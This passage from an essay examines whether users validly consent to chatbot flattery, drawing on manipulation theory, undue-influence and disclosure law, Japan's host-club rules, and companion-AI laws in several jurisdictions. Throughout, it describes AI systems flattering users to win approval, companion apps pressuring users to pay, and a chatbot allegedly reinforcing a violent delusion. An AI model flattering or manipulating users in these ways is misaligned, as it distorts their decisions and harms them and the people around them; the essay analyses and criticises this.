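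When customers can't judge quality, rivals compete on how good their products seem. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* rated the accuracy-first chatbot less satisfying, so a company that released it might lose a head-to-head trial even if it gave better advice. Reputation is a weak check for a similar reason. The soggy cereal café became a public joke because the flattery was absurd, but flattery often seems fair to the person flattered, and people don't post screenshots of answers that seem fair. Ridicule may therefore reduce gushing praise but leave a subtler bias in the user's favor. Competition is an even weaker check once a user is attached to a particular companion.

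The argument from profit is therefore strong for some uses of a chatbot and weak for others. If Dana asks for a spreadsheet formula, she finds out within seconds whether it works, so her thumbs-up is good evidence that she got what she wanted. Her thumbs-up for an opinion about her sister is much worse evidence of that.

The argument doesn't depend on profit. A charity that judged its chatbot by return visits would select for the same behavior as a company seeking profit. A biscuit manufacturer that adjusts its recipe to whatever sells best can't cite its sales as proof that people endorse how many biscuits they eat. Profit does add a constant pressure to raise approval, and it gives the company a reason not to examine too closely what that approval means.

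### Is it manipulation?

If a company manipulated Dana into approving, the problem would not only be one of evidence, because manipulation can make consent invalid. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether tuned flattery counts depends on the definition.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence over someone's decisions. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends put the finest ones in front of you. They are tempting you, not manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing and take it into account. Suppose other friends want you to stay sober, so they quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol where they know you will see them, and you decide not to drink. According to Susser and colleagues, these friends have manipulated you, even though you agree with their aim,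 because they influenced your decision without your knowledge.

They add that manipulative practices usually exploit some weakness in how people decide, and are more worrying the more closely they target a particular person's weaknesses. An AI companion that has been told about a user's divorce can tailor its words to her more closely than a billboard can. But the only strict requirements for manipulation are that the influence is hidden and that someone intends it to be.

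Like Crisp's argument about advertising, this definition counts against flattery that passes for an impartial opinion, but not against the support Dana requested, which is like the martinis. But if the April update resulted from a measurement error, nobody at OpenAI intended to hide anything, so by this definition the people who received it weren't manipulated, however little they understood about the answers. That result is odd because the theory is meant to explain what is wrong with steering people without their knowledge.

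Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert called Zaire notices more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is getting them, and the profit motive is obvious to her, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to plan for children.

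Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip like the father's has either been coerced or given in to a bad reason. Klenk thinks this has an awkward consequence. If exposing manipulation ended it, people who could see through it would be partly to blame for letting it happen, and governments would find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the companies.

He proposes instead that people manipulate someone when they set out to influence her and don't care whether their method shows her any reasons she has for doing what they want. He first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) he calls it indifference, and he no longer requires that anyone intend the influence, only that a system have the function of influencing people. His example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which picks videos that keep people watching, regardless of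 whether they have a reason to watch them.

Klenk's definition fits the argument from profit closely. Suppose a chatbot tells Dana that she can afford the lease because sentences like that tend to earn a thumbs-up. Her actual rent and takings don't explain the answer, so it counts as manipulative even though nobody meant to mislead her. But OpenAI's models were also rewarded for correctness in training, so reasons probably explain part of what they write. The definition is also so broad that it covers parents who get a small child into a coat by whatever method works. Klenk accepts that manipulation of this kind is often harmless, and that his view needs refining to avoid condemning too many AI systems. So the fact that flattery is manipulative in his sense doesn't show that it invalidates anyone's consent.

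In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we apply to people. He counts it as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse in somewhat idealised conditions, such as having more relevant information. This is a better test for questions of consent because it doesn't require guessing the company's intentions. The same praise could be harmless to Gareth, who would still want it, and manipulative to Nadia if it led her to stop trusting her own judgement. But someone has to work out what each person would endorse, which the company's records don't show.

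Users often take part in influencing themselves, as Dana did when she typed her instruction. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) borrow the media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for influence that people readily tolerate because it is part of default settings and ordinary conversation. They suggest adding friction to protect people from it. Dana is less of a victim because she took part, but the chatbot's opinion of the lease is no more reliable.

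It also matters which decision the flattery influences, since flattery can be what the user is buying or a way to sell her something. If a companion's avatar beams at Walter while he decides whether to upgrade, the flattery may undermine his consent to pay. If he has already paid, and the companion tells him that his old friends never appreciated him, his consent to the subscription may be sound while his decision to stop calling them is not. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, examines whether manipulation always undermines autonomy or only often does. The weaker claim seems right, since the drinker whose friends shared the articles ended up doing what he already thought he should.

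### Exploitation with consent

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of him. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that this can be done with the person's valid consent and to his benefit. On Wertheimer's view, even if a company exploits lonely users, it doesn't follow that they haven't really consented.

For example, in an English case of 1903, the master of a tug offered a ship in danger the choice of "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, and he was better off paying than sinking. The judge still refused to enforce the price and awarded £200 instead. Only the terms of the deal were wrong, since everyone wanted the rescue to happen.

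Wertheimer usually counts a price as fair if it is what someone in no special difficulty would pay in a competitive market. Suppose Walter's app costs new customers $20 a month, and the company discovers that long-standing users dread losing their companions. It raises their price to $35. Walter pays because he would still rather have the app than go without it in the evenings. He has consented and he still gains, but he pays $15 a month more than a new customer because he is attached to his companion.

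Pataranutaporn and Mahari, in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, suggest that the allure of AI companions may make consent to them "illusory", especially for the many people whose alternative is "nothing at all". On Wertheimer's view, Walter's lack of an alternative is a better reason to examine what the company charges than to deny that he agreed. Cancelling the deal for his sake would leave him with the empty evening. Wertheimer also held that the state is not always entitled to forbid an exploitative exchange.

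Besides money, a user may give the company private information that helps it sell advertising. It also becomes doubtful that both sides benefit once the flattery affects the user's other decisions. If Dana signs a ruinous lease because her chatbot praised it, a fair subscription price doesn't mean she gained from the exchange.

### Undue influence

English judges have long had to decide whether to trust a person's consent when the other party was well placed to influence it. In the 1870s, Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave the sisterhood almost all her property. Its rules forbade sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. She later left and sued for what remained of the money. In *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal held that she had waited too long, but that she could otherwise have recovered it even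 though nobody had bullied or cheated her.

Lord Justice Lindley said that the doctrine of undue influence saves people from "being victimised by other people", as The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and its responsibilities* reported at the time. He explained that it doesn't exist to protect them from their own folly. A court can therefore apply it without deciding whether it is foolish to want praise, which makes it a useful model for flattery.

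The House of Lords restated the rules in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), a group of cases in which most of the wives had mortgaged their interest in the family home to support their husbands' debts. Normally, a person who alleges undue influence must prove it. Lord Nicholls explained that the burden of producing evidence shifts to the other side if she can show two things:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over her.
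2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives don't readily account for it.

In some relationships, including those of solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts presume influence, so a person challenging a transaction doesn't have to prove that she trusted the other party. She must still point to something odd about the transaction. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent, or every patient's agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fee.

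*Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (Court of Appeal, 2002) shows how the rule works when the person with influence has been kind. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone and had trouble walking. His neighbour Susan Osborn helped him home from outside a supermarket, and went on to shop and cook for him and visit him in hospital. He told her more than once that he would like her to have his savings, and in 1999 she cashed in his investments and received £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets. She asked whether he was sure, but never told him the amount or mentioned the tax he would owe.

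The trial judge believed that Pritler had meant to give her the money, but the Court of Appeal set the gift aside because nobody could show that he had made it after "full, free and informed thought". In cases like this, the court doesn't need to find that the recipient did anything wrong.

A similar rule might apply to a user and a chatbot company. Many users of companion apps trust them enough to meet the first condition, and Lord Nicholls said that no list of relationships could be complete. He also said that a bank doesn't normally acquire this kind of influence over a customer, so courts wouldn't assume trust in a business. The second condition is harder to meet. A $20 subscription, like the doctor's reasonable fee, needs no explanation. But if Walter spent $15,000 of his savings in a year on virtual presents for his companion, it would be reasonable to make the company show that he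 had acted freely. It couldn't do so by producing his purchase history, because the purchases are what need explaining.

A warning on the payment screen might not be enough. Lord Nicholls noted that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence, so even proof of independent advice doesn't necessarily show that the person decided freely. How much the advice counts depends on whether it freed them from that influence.

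This rule sensibly treats a payment as suspicious only when it comes with influence and with something that ordinary motives don't explain. But the courts developed it for large, visible transfers. Nadia's fee never rises and no single month looks strange, so the rule would probably never apply to her, even though the compliments' effect on her judgement builds up over time.

### Disclosing a financial interest

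A second legal model deals with what people need to know about the person advising them. In 1976 a doctor at UCLA's medical centre recommended that John Moore, who had leukaemia, have his spleen removed. For years afterwards Moore travelled back from Seattle to give samples of blood and other tissue. The doctor was using Moore's cells for research and stood to make money from them, but had not told him. The university patented a cell line from Moore's spleen.

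In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose research or financial interests that might affect his medical judgement. It reasoned that such a doctor may be tempted to order procedures that help his research but do little for the patient, and that a reasonable patient would want to know this. The court let Moore, the patient, sue over the lack of disclosure, but rejected his claim that he still owned the cells taken from his body.

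Moore knew that his doctor earned a living from treating him, but not that the doctor had a further reason to recommend the visits. Dana is in a comparable position if she knows about her monthly fee but not that the company trains its model on users' approval, or picks the version that brings the most people back. Knowing how the company chooses between a frank answer and a pleasing one would help her decide how far to trust the answers, while being told that it makes a profit would add nothing to what she knows.

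A chatbot company doesn't owe Dana a doctor's duties merely because she asks it for advice, so *Moore* can serve as a model but isn't a precedent. Some evidence also suggests that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

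If a notice warns Dana about flattery, the company that trains the chatbot might feel less obliged to reduce it, though the chatbot itself presumably won't feel entitled to flatter her. The notice tells Dana that the advice may be biased, but it doesn't improve the advice, and she would still have to guess how much to discount it.

### Flattery for sale in Japan's host clubs

Host clubs are a hard case for the argument that profit weakens consent, because their customers know they are paying for flattery. Women go there to drink with attentive young men, and sometimes spend tens of thousands of dollars in a night, according to The Star's *Intimate no more?* (2025). A host flirts only with women who pay, but the club tries to make each customer feel that his sweet remarks come from genuine attraction, as SoraNews24's *Japanese host and host clubs no longer allowed to take advantage of* (2025)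 explains. A customer can therefore know that she is paying and still be unsure whether the host is attracted to her.

In 2025 Japan tightened its law on host clubs, after women had run up large debts and hosts had pressed them into prostitution or other sex work to pay. The Star reported that the new law bans exploiting women's romantic feelings to manipulate them into ordering overpriced drinks. The rule is narrower than that, according to a summary by the public safety authorities in Kagoshima Prefecture, *風俗営業等の規制及び業務の適正化に関する法律の一部改正* (2025). A club breaks the rule if it knows that a customer has romantic feelings for a member of staff, takes advantage of them, and uses certain tactics to distress or confuse her into ordering.

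A poster from the National Police Agency gives examples. One host tells a customer to order champagne if she doesn't want to break up, and another says they will marry if he becomes the club's number one. Tokyo Weekender describes a host who claims he will face a penalty such as demotion unless the customer keeps spending. The law also applies to other businesses where staff entertain customers, including those where women entertain men.

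The penalties depend on the kind of pressure.

| What the club does | Consequence under the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Flatters and flirts with a paying customer | None |
| Uses her romantic feelings to distress her into ordering | Breach of a conduct rule, with no criminal penalty |
| Intimidates her into ordering or paying | Up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million |
| Uses threats or enticement to demand that she earn the money illegally | Up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million |

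A club that breaks the conduct rule gets a warning and instructions to change, and can eventually lose its licence, Tokyo Weekender reports. The main rules took effect on 28 June 2025. Jiji Press' *Fewer People Accused in Japan over Host Clubs in 2025* reports that police acted against 143 people that year, 64 fewer than in 2024, and that consultations with police over bills fell by 407 to 2,369. The new rules were in force for only half the year, so these figures can't show how much the rules helped.

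Japan's legislators thus left people free to buy flattery but restricted what a club may do with the feelings it produces. The host who demands champagne is open about wanting money and about what will happen if the customer refuses. By Susser and colleagues' definition, he may not be manipulating her unless he is also lying about his feelings. Klenk's definition clearly covers him, because he chose the threat for its effect on her and doesn't care whether she has a good reason to order. The conduct rule seems justified under either definition, because she agreed to pay for his company and he is using her fear of losing it to get her to agree to something else.

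Similar things have happened on companion apps. The young woman who had to buy more messages to make up with her companion was much like a customer who orders champagne to save a relationship with a host. She spent far less, though, and the company stood to gain from the quarrel rather than a host. There was also no person on the other side who could have decided to leave her.

The comparison has its limits. A host club's customer can watch her favourite flatter the woman at the next table, which reminds her what sort of place she is in. A chatbot's user gets no such reminder, because she sees only her own conversation. A rule about distressing demands also wouldn't apply where nobody makes a demand, as when a host is so charming that his customer orders champagne unprompted, or when a chatbot never asks Nadia for anything but has become the only critic whose opinion she wants.

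## Who may overrule a user who chooses flattery?

Japan's lawmakers left adults free to buy flattery. A stricter government could ban chatbots from flattering anyone, including people like Dana who have asked for it, and a provider could stop flattering her overnight by changing its model. Either would need to answer the case for leaving her alone.

### The case for the user

Adults often choose comfort over candour, and nobody asks them to show that they have thought it through. A bride may show her dress to the friend who will love it rather than the one who will criticise it, and a patient may leave a brusque doctor for a kinder one.

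Some users know that their chatbots flatter them. Caddy (2026), a journalist, found AI's constant praise annoying and then met people who love it. The article's title, *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, quotes a user who recognised the flattery and enjoyed it anyway, although people also talk of "dopamine hits" when they describe compulsions. Others describe larger benefits, like the Norwegian woman who credited her Replika companion with helping her manage lifelong anxiety. One defender of GPT-4o wanted only "to be able to pick who I talk to".

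The experiments don't clearly show that users who choose flattery are choosing badly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, the benefits people felt were larger than the social harms. Someone could reasonably accept slightly less satisfying lunches with friends in return for feeling understood every evening. Researchers can measure both effects, but they can't tell that person how much each should matter.

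Doubts about a user's consent can also hide contempt for the user. Figueroa retells a story about ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. His secretary knew it was only a program, yet she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum was surprised that she became so involved with it, but perhaps she just wanted privacy, as she might have while writing a diary.

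In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson mocked insulting help by imagining a government that compensates people for their bad luck and writes to the "ugly and socially awkward" to say how sad it is that nobody wants to be their friend. A regulator who told Walter that he needed protection from his evening conversations would insult him in much the same way. Anyone who questions consent only when the user is lonely is probably objecting to the loneliness. Few people would ask a married man to prove that, on reflection, he endorses watching four hours of television a night.

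A weakness of this case is that users can describe some effects better than others. They know how a companion makes them feel and how losing it would affect them, but they are less reliable about slow changes in themselves, such as Dana's shrinking patience with her sister. Altman's principle, "treat adults like adults", is a good one, but companies also have an interest in arguing for it because it helps them sell subscriptions.

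### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's patient

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of leaving people alone, John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Other people may warn him, argue with him or beg him to stop, but they may not force him. Mill didn't extend this protection to children.

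Mill allowed some interference to prevent mistakes. If a man is stepping onto a bridge that is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him, an official may grab him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly. Dana's situation is usually like the risky bridge, because the harm is uncertain and there is plenty of time to talk to her. But someone who has been confiding in an AI companion until four in the morning could fairly be called absorbed, so Mill's exception may apply.

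Mill also called alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil", and thought it justified restrictions on them that would otherwise be illegitimate. Yet he opposed limiting the number of beer houses just to make beer harder to get, because that treated working people as children. So his principle protects Dana's freedom to ask for flattery more firmly than a company's freedom to encourage her.

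In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism. *Soft paternalism* allows others to stop a person from harming himself if his choice isn't voluntary enough, or to delay him while they find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* allows them to override even a fully voluntary choice for his own good. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

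In one of Feinberg's examples, a patient asks for a drug that his doctor thinks will harm him. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about a medical fact, and refusing him doesn't go against what he really wants. If he says he wants to be harmed, the doctor has good reason to wonder about his state of mind. But if he says he knows the risk and the pleasure will be worth it, Feinberg thought the decision was the patient's to make.

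Dana might likewise insist that constant agreement doesn't affect her judgement. The experiments suggest that she would be wrong, and somebody should tell her so. But if she replies that she would rather have the comfort and put up with some bad advice, she is no longer making a factual mistake.

Feinberg also thought that a choice must be more fully voluntary when the possible harm is more serious or harder to reverse. By that standard, Dana's request is enough to justify a kind message about her father, but an instruction that could lead her to sign a ten-year lease requires better evidence that she understands it.

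### Why doubt favours checking over forbidding

If nobody knows whether people's choices are voluntary, a check can separate some of the voluntary choices from the others, whereas a ban treats them all alike. Suppose 1,000 people ask for flattery. If they learned what it does, 600 would keep it and 400 would reject it. Each of the 600 gains $50 a year from it by their own estimate, and each of the 400 loses $60 a year. A check costs everyone $2 in nuisance and stops half of the 400, but it also deters 5% of the 600. The table shows the total gain or loss, both in this case and if each of the 400 loses $200 instead.

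| Policy | Losses of $60 each | Losses of $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | +$6,000 | −$50,000 |
| Check | +$14,500 | −$13,500 |
| Forbid | $0 | $0 |

Checking does best when the losses are small, because a ban takes away everything the 600 people gain, but a ban does better when the losses are large, because the check misses 200 people who are being badly hurt. So doubtful consent can support a ban only if the harm is serious and there is no reliable check. Most of the effects of flattery that researchers have measured are small. But an AI companion that encourages a user's plan for suicide can do serious harm, and hardly anyone who asks for support is asking for that.

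Feinberg would have objected to settling the question by adding up gains and losses, because he thought that overriding a voluntary choice wrongs the person even if it does more good overall. On his view, a government that banned flattery to protect the 400 would have to give the 600 a better justification than that their interests were outweighed.

A check can also settle the doubt about a particular person. If Dana passes it, anyone who still wants to stop her has to defend hard paternalism openly. But officials who dislike flattery might keep raising the standard until nobody who enjoys it can pass. Gareth, who happily tells his chatbot to gush about his singing, must be able to pass a fair check without changing his mind.

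Some philosophers defend hard paternalism. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly argues that people so predictably make choices that defeat their *own* goals that the state may forbid some of those choices, such as buying cigarettes. Her argument has some force in the case of the lease, because Dana wants a solvent business and flattery about her spreadsheet works against that. It has little force against Gareth, whose goal is to hear "bravo". A general ban would treat both cases alike, even though the same person may want an honest assessment on one occasion and praise on another.

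### Harm to other people

Mill's principle always permitted interference to protect others. The user's consent doesn't matter in such cases, because Dana can accept risks for herself but not for her sister.

Harm to others still has to mean more than disappointment. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice made people less willing to repair a quarrel, so Dana's sister may never get an apology that a more candid adviser would have prompted. That is a real loss, but nobody has a right to be reconciled with a relative, and a loyal friend could have given Dana the same advice. If the chatbot helped Dana publish the claim that her sister had killed their father, her sister would have a legitimate complaint.

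Figueroa mentions a woman who discovered that her husband had spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend. Mill thought that a man whose extravagance left him unable to support his family deserved punishment for failing them, not for the extravagance. By that reasoning, the wife's complaint would be just as strong if her husband had spent the money on golf, so it supports her claim to a share of their savings but not a rule against virtual girlfriends.

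The most serious cases involve violence. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him. If that is true, it makes no difference how much he wanted the chatbot to agree with him. When a user describes a particular person as a dangerous enemy, that person's safety gives the provider a reason to withhold agreement, apart from the user's own good.

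If flattery made millions of users slightly less patient with their families, the total harm could also be large, even if no single relative could prove enough to go to court. Governments regulate air pollution on similar grounds, but pollution has measurable effects on the people who breathe it, whereas the evidence on flattery is a slight drop in users' own satisfaction with other people. That is enough to justify studying the effect on families, but not restricting what adults may ask for.

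### User, provider, business or state

Dana knows better than anyone what the comfort is worth to her, but she sees only her own conversations. The provider can compare millions of users and run experiments on them, but it profits from how it uses the results. The state earns nothing from her renewals and can bind every company at once, but it knows little about her and has to write rules that fit everybody. A business that deploys somebody else's model often knows what the conversation is for.

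A provider needs less justification for refusing to flatter a user than a government needs for banning flattery. Refusing isn't always paternalistic, since a doctor who won't lie to a patient who wants to be lied to may simply be protecting her own honesty. The user can also go to another provider, while a legal ban would apply to all of them. Being able to switch matters less to someone already attached to an AI companion, because no other provider can supply that companion.

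Outsiders should be as sceptical when a provider cites safety for removing a feature as when it cites users' wishes for adding one. Luka faced an Italian order and wary investors when it stopped its companions' erotic roleplay. OpenAI was facing lawsuits when it withdrew GPT-4o, and a company that retires an old model no longer has to maintain it. Both companies may also have been sincerely worried about users.

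Liability exists partly to make companies care about harm, so fear of lawsuits isn't a disreputable motive. But liability makes companies care most about harms that lead to lawsuits. A family may sue over a suicide, but neither the thousands of people who lose a comforting companion nor Nadia, whose confidence in her own judgement has slowly worn away, has much to sue over. A provider that follows its lawyers' advice may therefore remove features that many people value and leave subtler flattery alone.

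The deploying business has its own reasons to decide whether a chatbot flatters users. If Nadia's firm pays for a chatbot to check drawings, it may turn the praise off even if she enjoys it, because mistakes in the drainage would affect its clients. It has no say in what she asks another chatbot at home. A hospice could reasonably make the opposite choice and ask for warmth. But a deploying business can also have the worst incentives, as when a companion app rents a model and instructs it to plead with users who try to leave. The model's maker can forbid this in its terms, though it may earn money from the extra messages.

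A sensible division would let users choose the tone at home and businesses choose it at work. The model's maker would set limits that neither could remove, such as never affirming a plan to hurt someone. The state would mainly enforce those limits where companies gain by loosening them. Its role would be smaller for adults than for children, whose consent carries less authority.

### Companion laws in New York and California

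New York's AI companion law has applied since 5 November 2025. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), an operator must tell users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, that they aren't communicating with a human, and must repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* forbids anyone to provide a companion without a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Neither section distinguishes adults from minors.

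Few people who want flattery need the notice to know that they are talking to software. Dana already knows. She may not know that the software would have supported her sister just as warmly, and the law doesn't require anyone to tell her.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) came next. For users of all ages, an operator must disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm. If the operator *knows* that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243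 as the first such law with protections tailored to minors.

SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Its duties fall on whoever makes the companion platform available, which may be a business that deploys the model rather than the company that made it. The law covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, even if it isn't sold as a companion, and the exemption for productivity tools applies only to bots that people use solely for productivity. The law may well cover Dana's general-purpose chatbot, but it doesn't limit how much the chatbot can flatter her.

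California has gone further for children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called "Adam's Law" in memory of Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that it imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature before the bill passed, operators would also have to prevent "overly sycophantic responses" to children and advertising during their conversations. OpenAI supported the law, perhaps out of real concern, though a large company can also afford compliance costs that would strain a smaller rival.

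### The European ban and the American inquiry

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids some manipulative systems outright. Its main ban on manipulation applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
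3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

If flattery led Dana to sign a ruinous lease, she could plausibly meet the last three conditions. She would have difficulty meeting the first, because she asked the chatbot to take her side. A user who received OpenAI's April 2025 update without asking for it would have a better case, but the company could reply that a training mistake isn't "purposeful". A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, also only if significant harm is likely. Walter's isolation might count as a social situation, but an hour of pleasant conversation is hardly significant harm.

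Article 5 largely follows soft paternalism. It protects people whose ability to decide is impaired but does not interfere with adults who knowingly choose comfort. It covers both adults and minors, and treats age as a possible vulnerability. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The United States has no comparable federal ban. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Luka, to explain how they test and monitor companion-like chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they "monetize user engagement", the information that outsiders most lack. The orders are part of a study without a specific law enforcement purpose, so they don't restrict what the companies do. A year later the agency also subpoenaed OpenAI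 and Anthropic over harms to consumers, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*.

### China's rule against excessive catering

China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closest to regulating flattery itself. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or question-answering tools that don't provide it. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or induce addiction. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, let them leave without coaxing them to stay, and give notice before closing a service. The notice requirement would have helped the Chinese women Figueroa describes, who were distressed when a popular "boyfriend app" shut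 abruptly in 2023. It doesn't clearly cover a change to a chatbot's personality, like the one at Replika.

Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other services of this kind. Providers must also give elderly users guidance and prominent warnings about risks, so Walter would get advice even if he didn't want it.

The central rule forbids catering to users excessively, but translations differ on what breaks it. The English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) bars providers from catering excessively, inducing dependence "or" undermining real relationships, so excessive catering might be enough by itself. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation forbids excessive catering that induces dependence or addiction and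 damages the user's relationships. Latham & Watkins also joins the parts with "and". On that reading, a companion could praise a user constantly without breaking the rule, as long as the user's relationships were not damaged.

Neither version makes an exception for an adult who asked for the flattery and understands it. The ban is therefore closer to hard paternalism than the European one, but its penalties are much lighter. Fines are up to about $15,000 in serious cases, or $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed, although the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

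| Measure | What it does for adults | What it adds for minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Informs, and forbids companions without a suicide protocol | Nothing in these sections |
| California's SB 243 | Informs, and requires a suicide protocol | Break reminders and limits on sexual content |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Forbids harmful manipulation and exploitation | Age can count as a vulnerability |
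| China's rules | Inform, restrict design and forbid excessive catering | Forbid virtual partners and relatives |
| FTC companion inquiry | Gathers information | Focuses on children and teenagers |

Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared the New York and California laws with a draft of China's rules in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedded values and procedural defence"). She argues that the American laws let people decide how intimate to become with an AI and leave them to bear the consequences, except in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their ties to other people. Her comparison seems right for adults, though California's 2026 law treats children as vulnerable too.

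China's approach can also involve other people in an adult's private decisions. Providers must collect details of a guardian or emergency contact where necessary, and must notify that person if the user faces a major financial loss. If Dana lived in China and her chatbot counted as a companion, the company might have to warn her emergency contact about the lease. That person could be her sister, if Dana listed her before they fell out.

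## What would make consent to flattery credible?

Most of these laws leave Dana free to ask for flattery, but they don't help anyone judge whether she means it. Several measures could make her request better evidence. How much a measure helps depends on a ratio:

*R* = P(yes | she would endorse the flattery on reflection) / P(yes | she would not)

If *R* is 1, her yes tells outsiders nothing. The higher it is, the more reason they have to believe her.

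### Candid answers unless the user asks otherwise

If a chatbot flatters everybody, a user's continued use can't show that she chose flattery. If it is frank until she asks it to flatter her, her request at least shows that she wanted a change, which bears on whether she agreed voluntarily.

OpenAI already has a rule of roughly this kind in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. In the 27 October version (OpenAI, 2025), "Don't be sycophantic" is a default that users can switch off, but only with an explicit instruction. Hints from the context can override less important defaults, such as avoiding swearing. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that defaults about truth and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

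One of OpenAI's examples is close to Dana's request. A frustrated user objects to hearing both sides, and the assistant agrees to frame things from the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation. It adds that the user can ask for the same in future conversations. The assistant doesn't find out why the user wants this, so someone who was briefly annoyed gets the same treatment as someone who has thought about it for weeks.

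If Dana's chatbot were ChatGPT, her instruction might not work. OpenAI promises that "customization" and "personalization" in ChatGPT will never override defaults as important as the one on sycophancy. Her line in the settings box could count as an explicit instruction, which switches that default off, or as customization, which doesn't.

It is unclear whether users would accept a chatbot that is frank by default. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* were less satisfied with the accuracy-first chatbot, but nobody seems to have measured how many users would turn flattery on if they had to ask for it.

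A provider could defeat this measure by making the frank version unpleasant, or by offering a "supportive mode" just after the chatbot has criticised somebody's plan. Users could also agree to flattery unknowingly when they change another setting. ChatGPT users can adjust its warmth, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and researchers who trained models to be warmer found the models became more sycophantic. OpenAI's setting may not have that effect, but a user who wants a friendlier tone can't tell from the menu whether it does.

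### Disclosing how the provider earns

Disclosure helps meet the information condition. From a useful notice, Dana would learn that the company earns money from her renewals, trains its models on users' approval, and compares versions partly by how often people come back. She would learn almost nothing from "We use your feedback to improve your experience", though it could describe the same practice.

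The evidence on notices is discouraging. Telling people that advice came from an AI didn't reduce the effect of flattery, and the advisers in Cain and colleagues' experiment exaggerated more after disclosing their interest. A notice about a chatbot company's income might work better, but nobody has tested one.

Dana would probably learn more from seeing what her chatbot would have told her sister. The company might choose a conversation in which the two answers hardly differ, so Dana should choose it herself.

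### Waiting and asking again

A delay helps separate a settled wish from a passing mood, and asking Dana again guards against a change in her state of mind since she typed the instruction. European consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, partly because people buy in haste.

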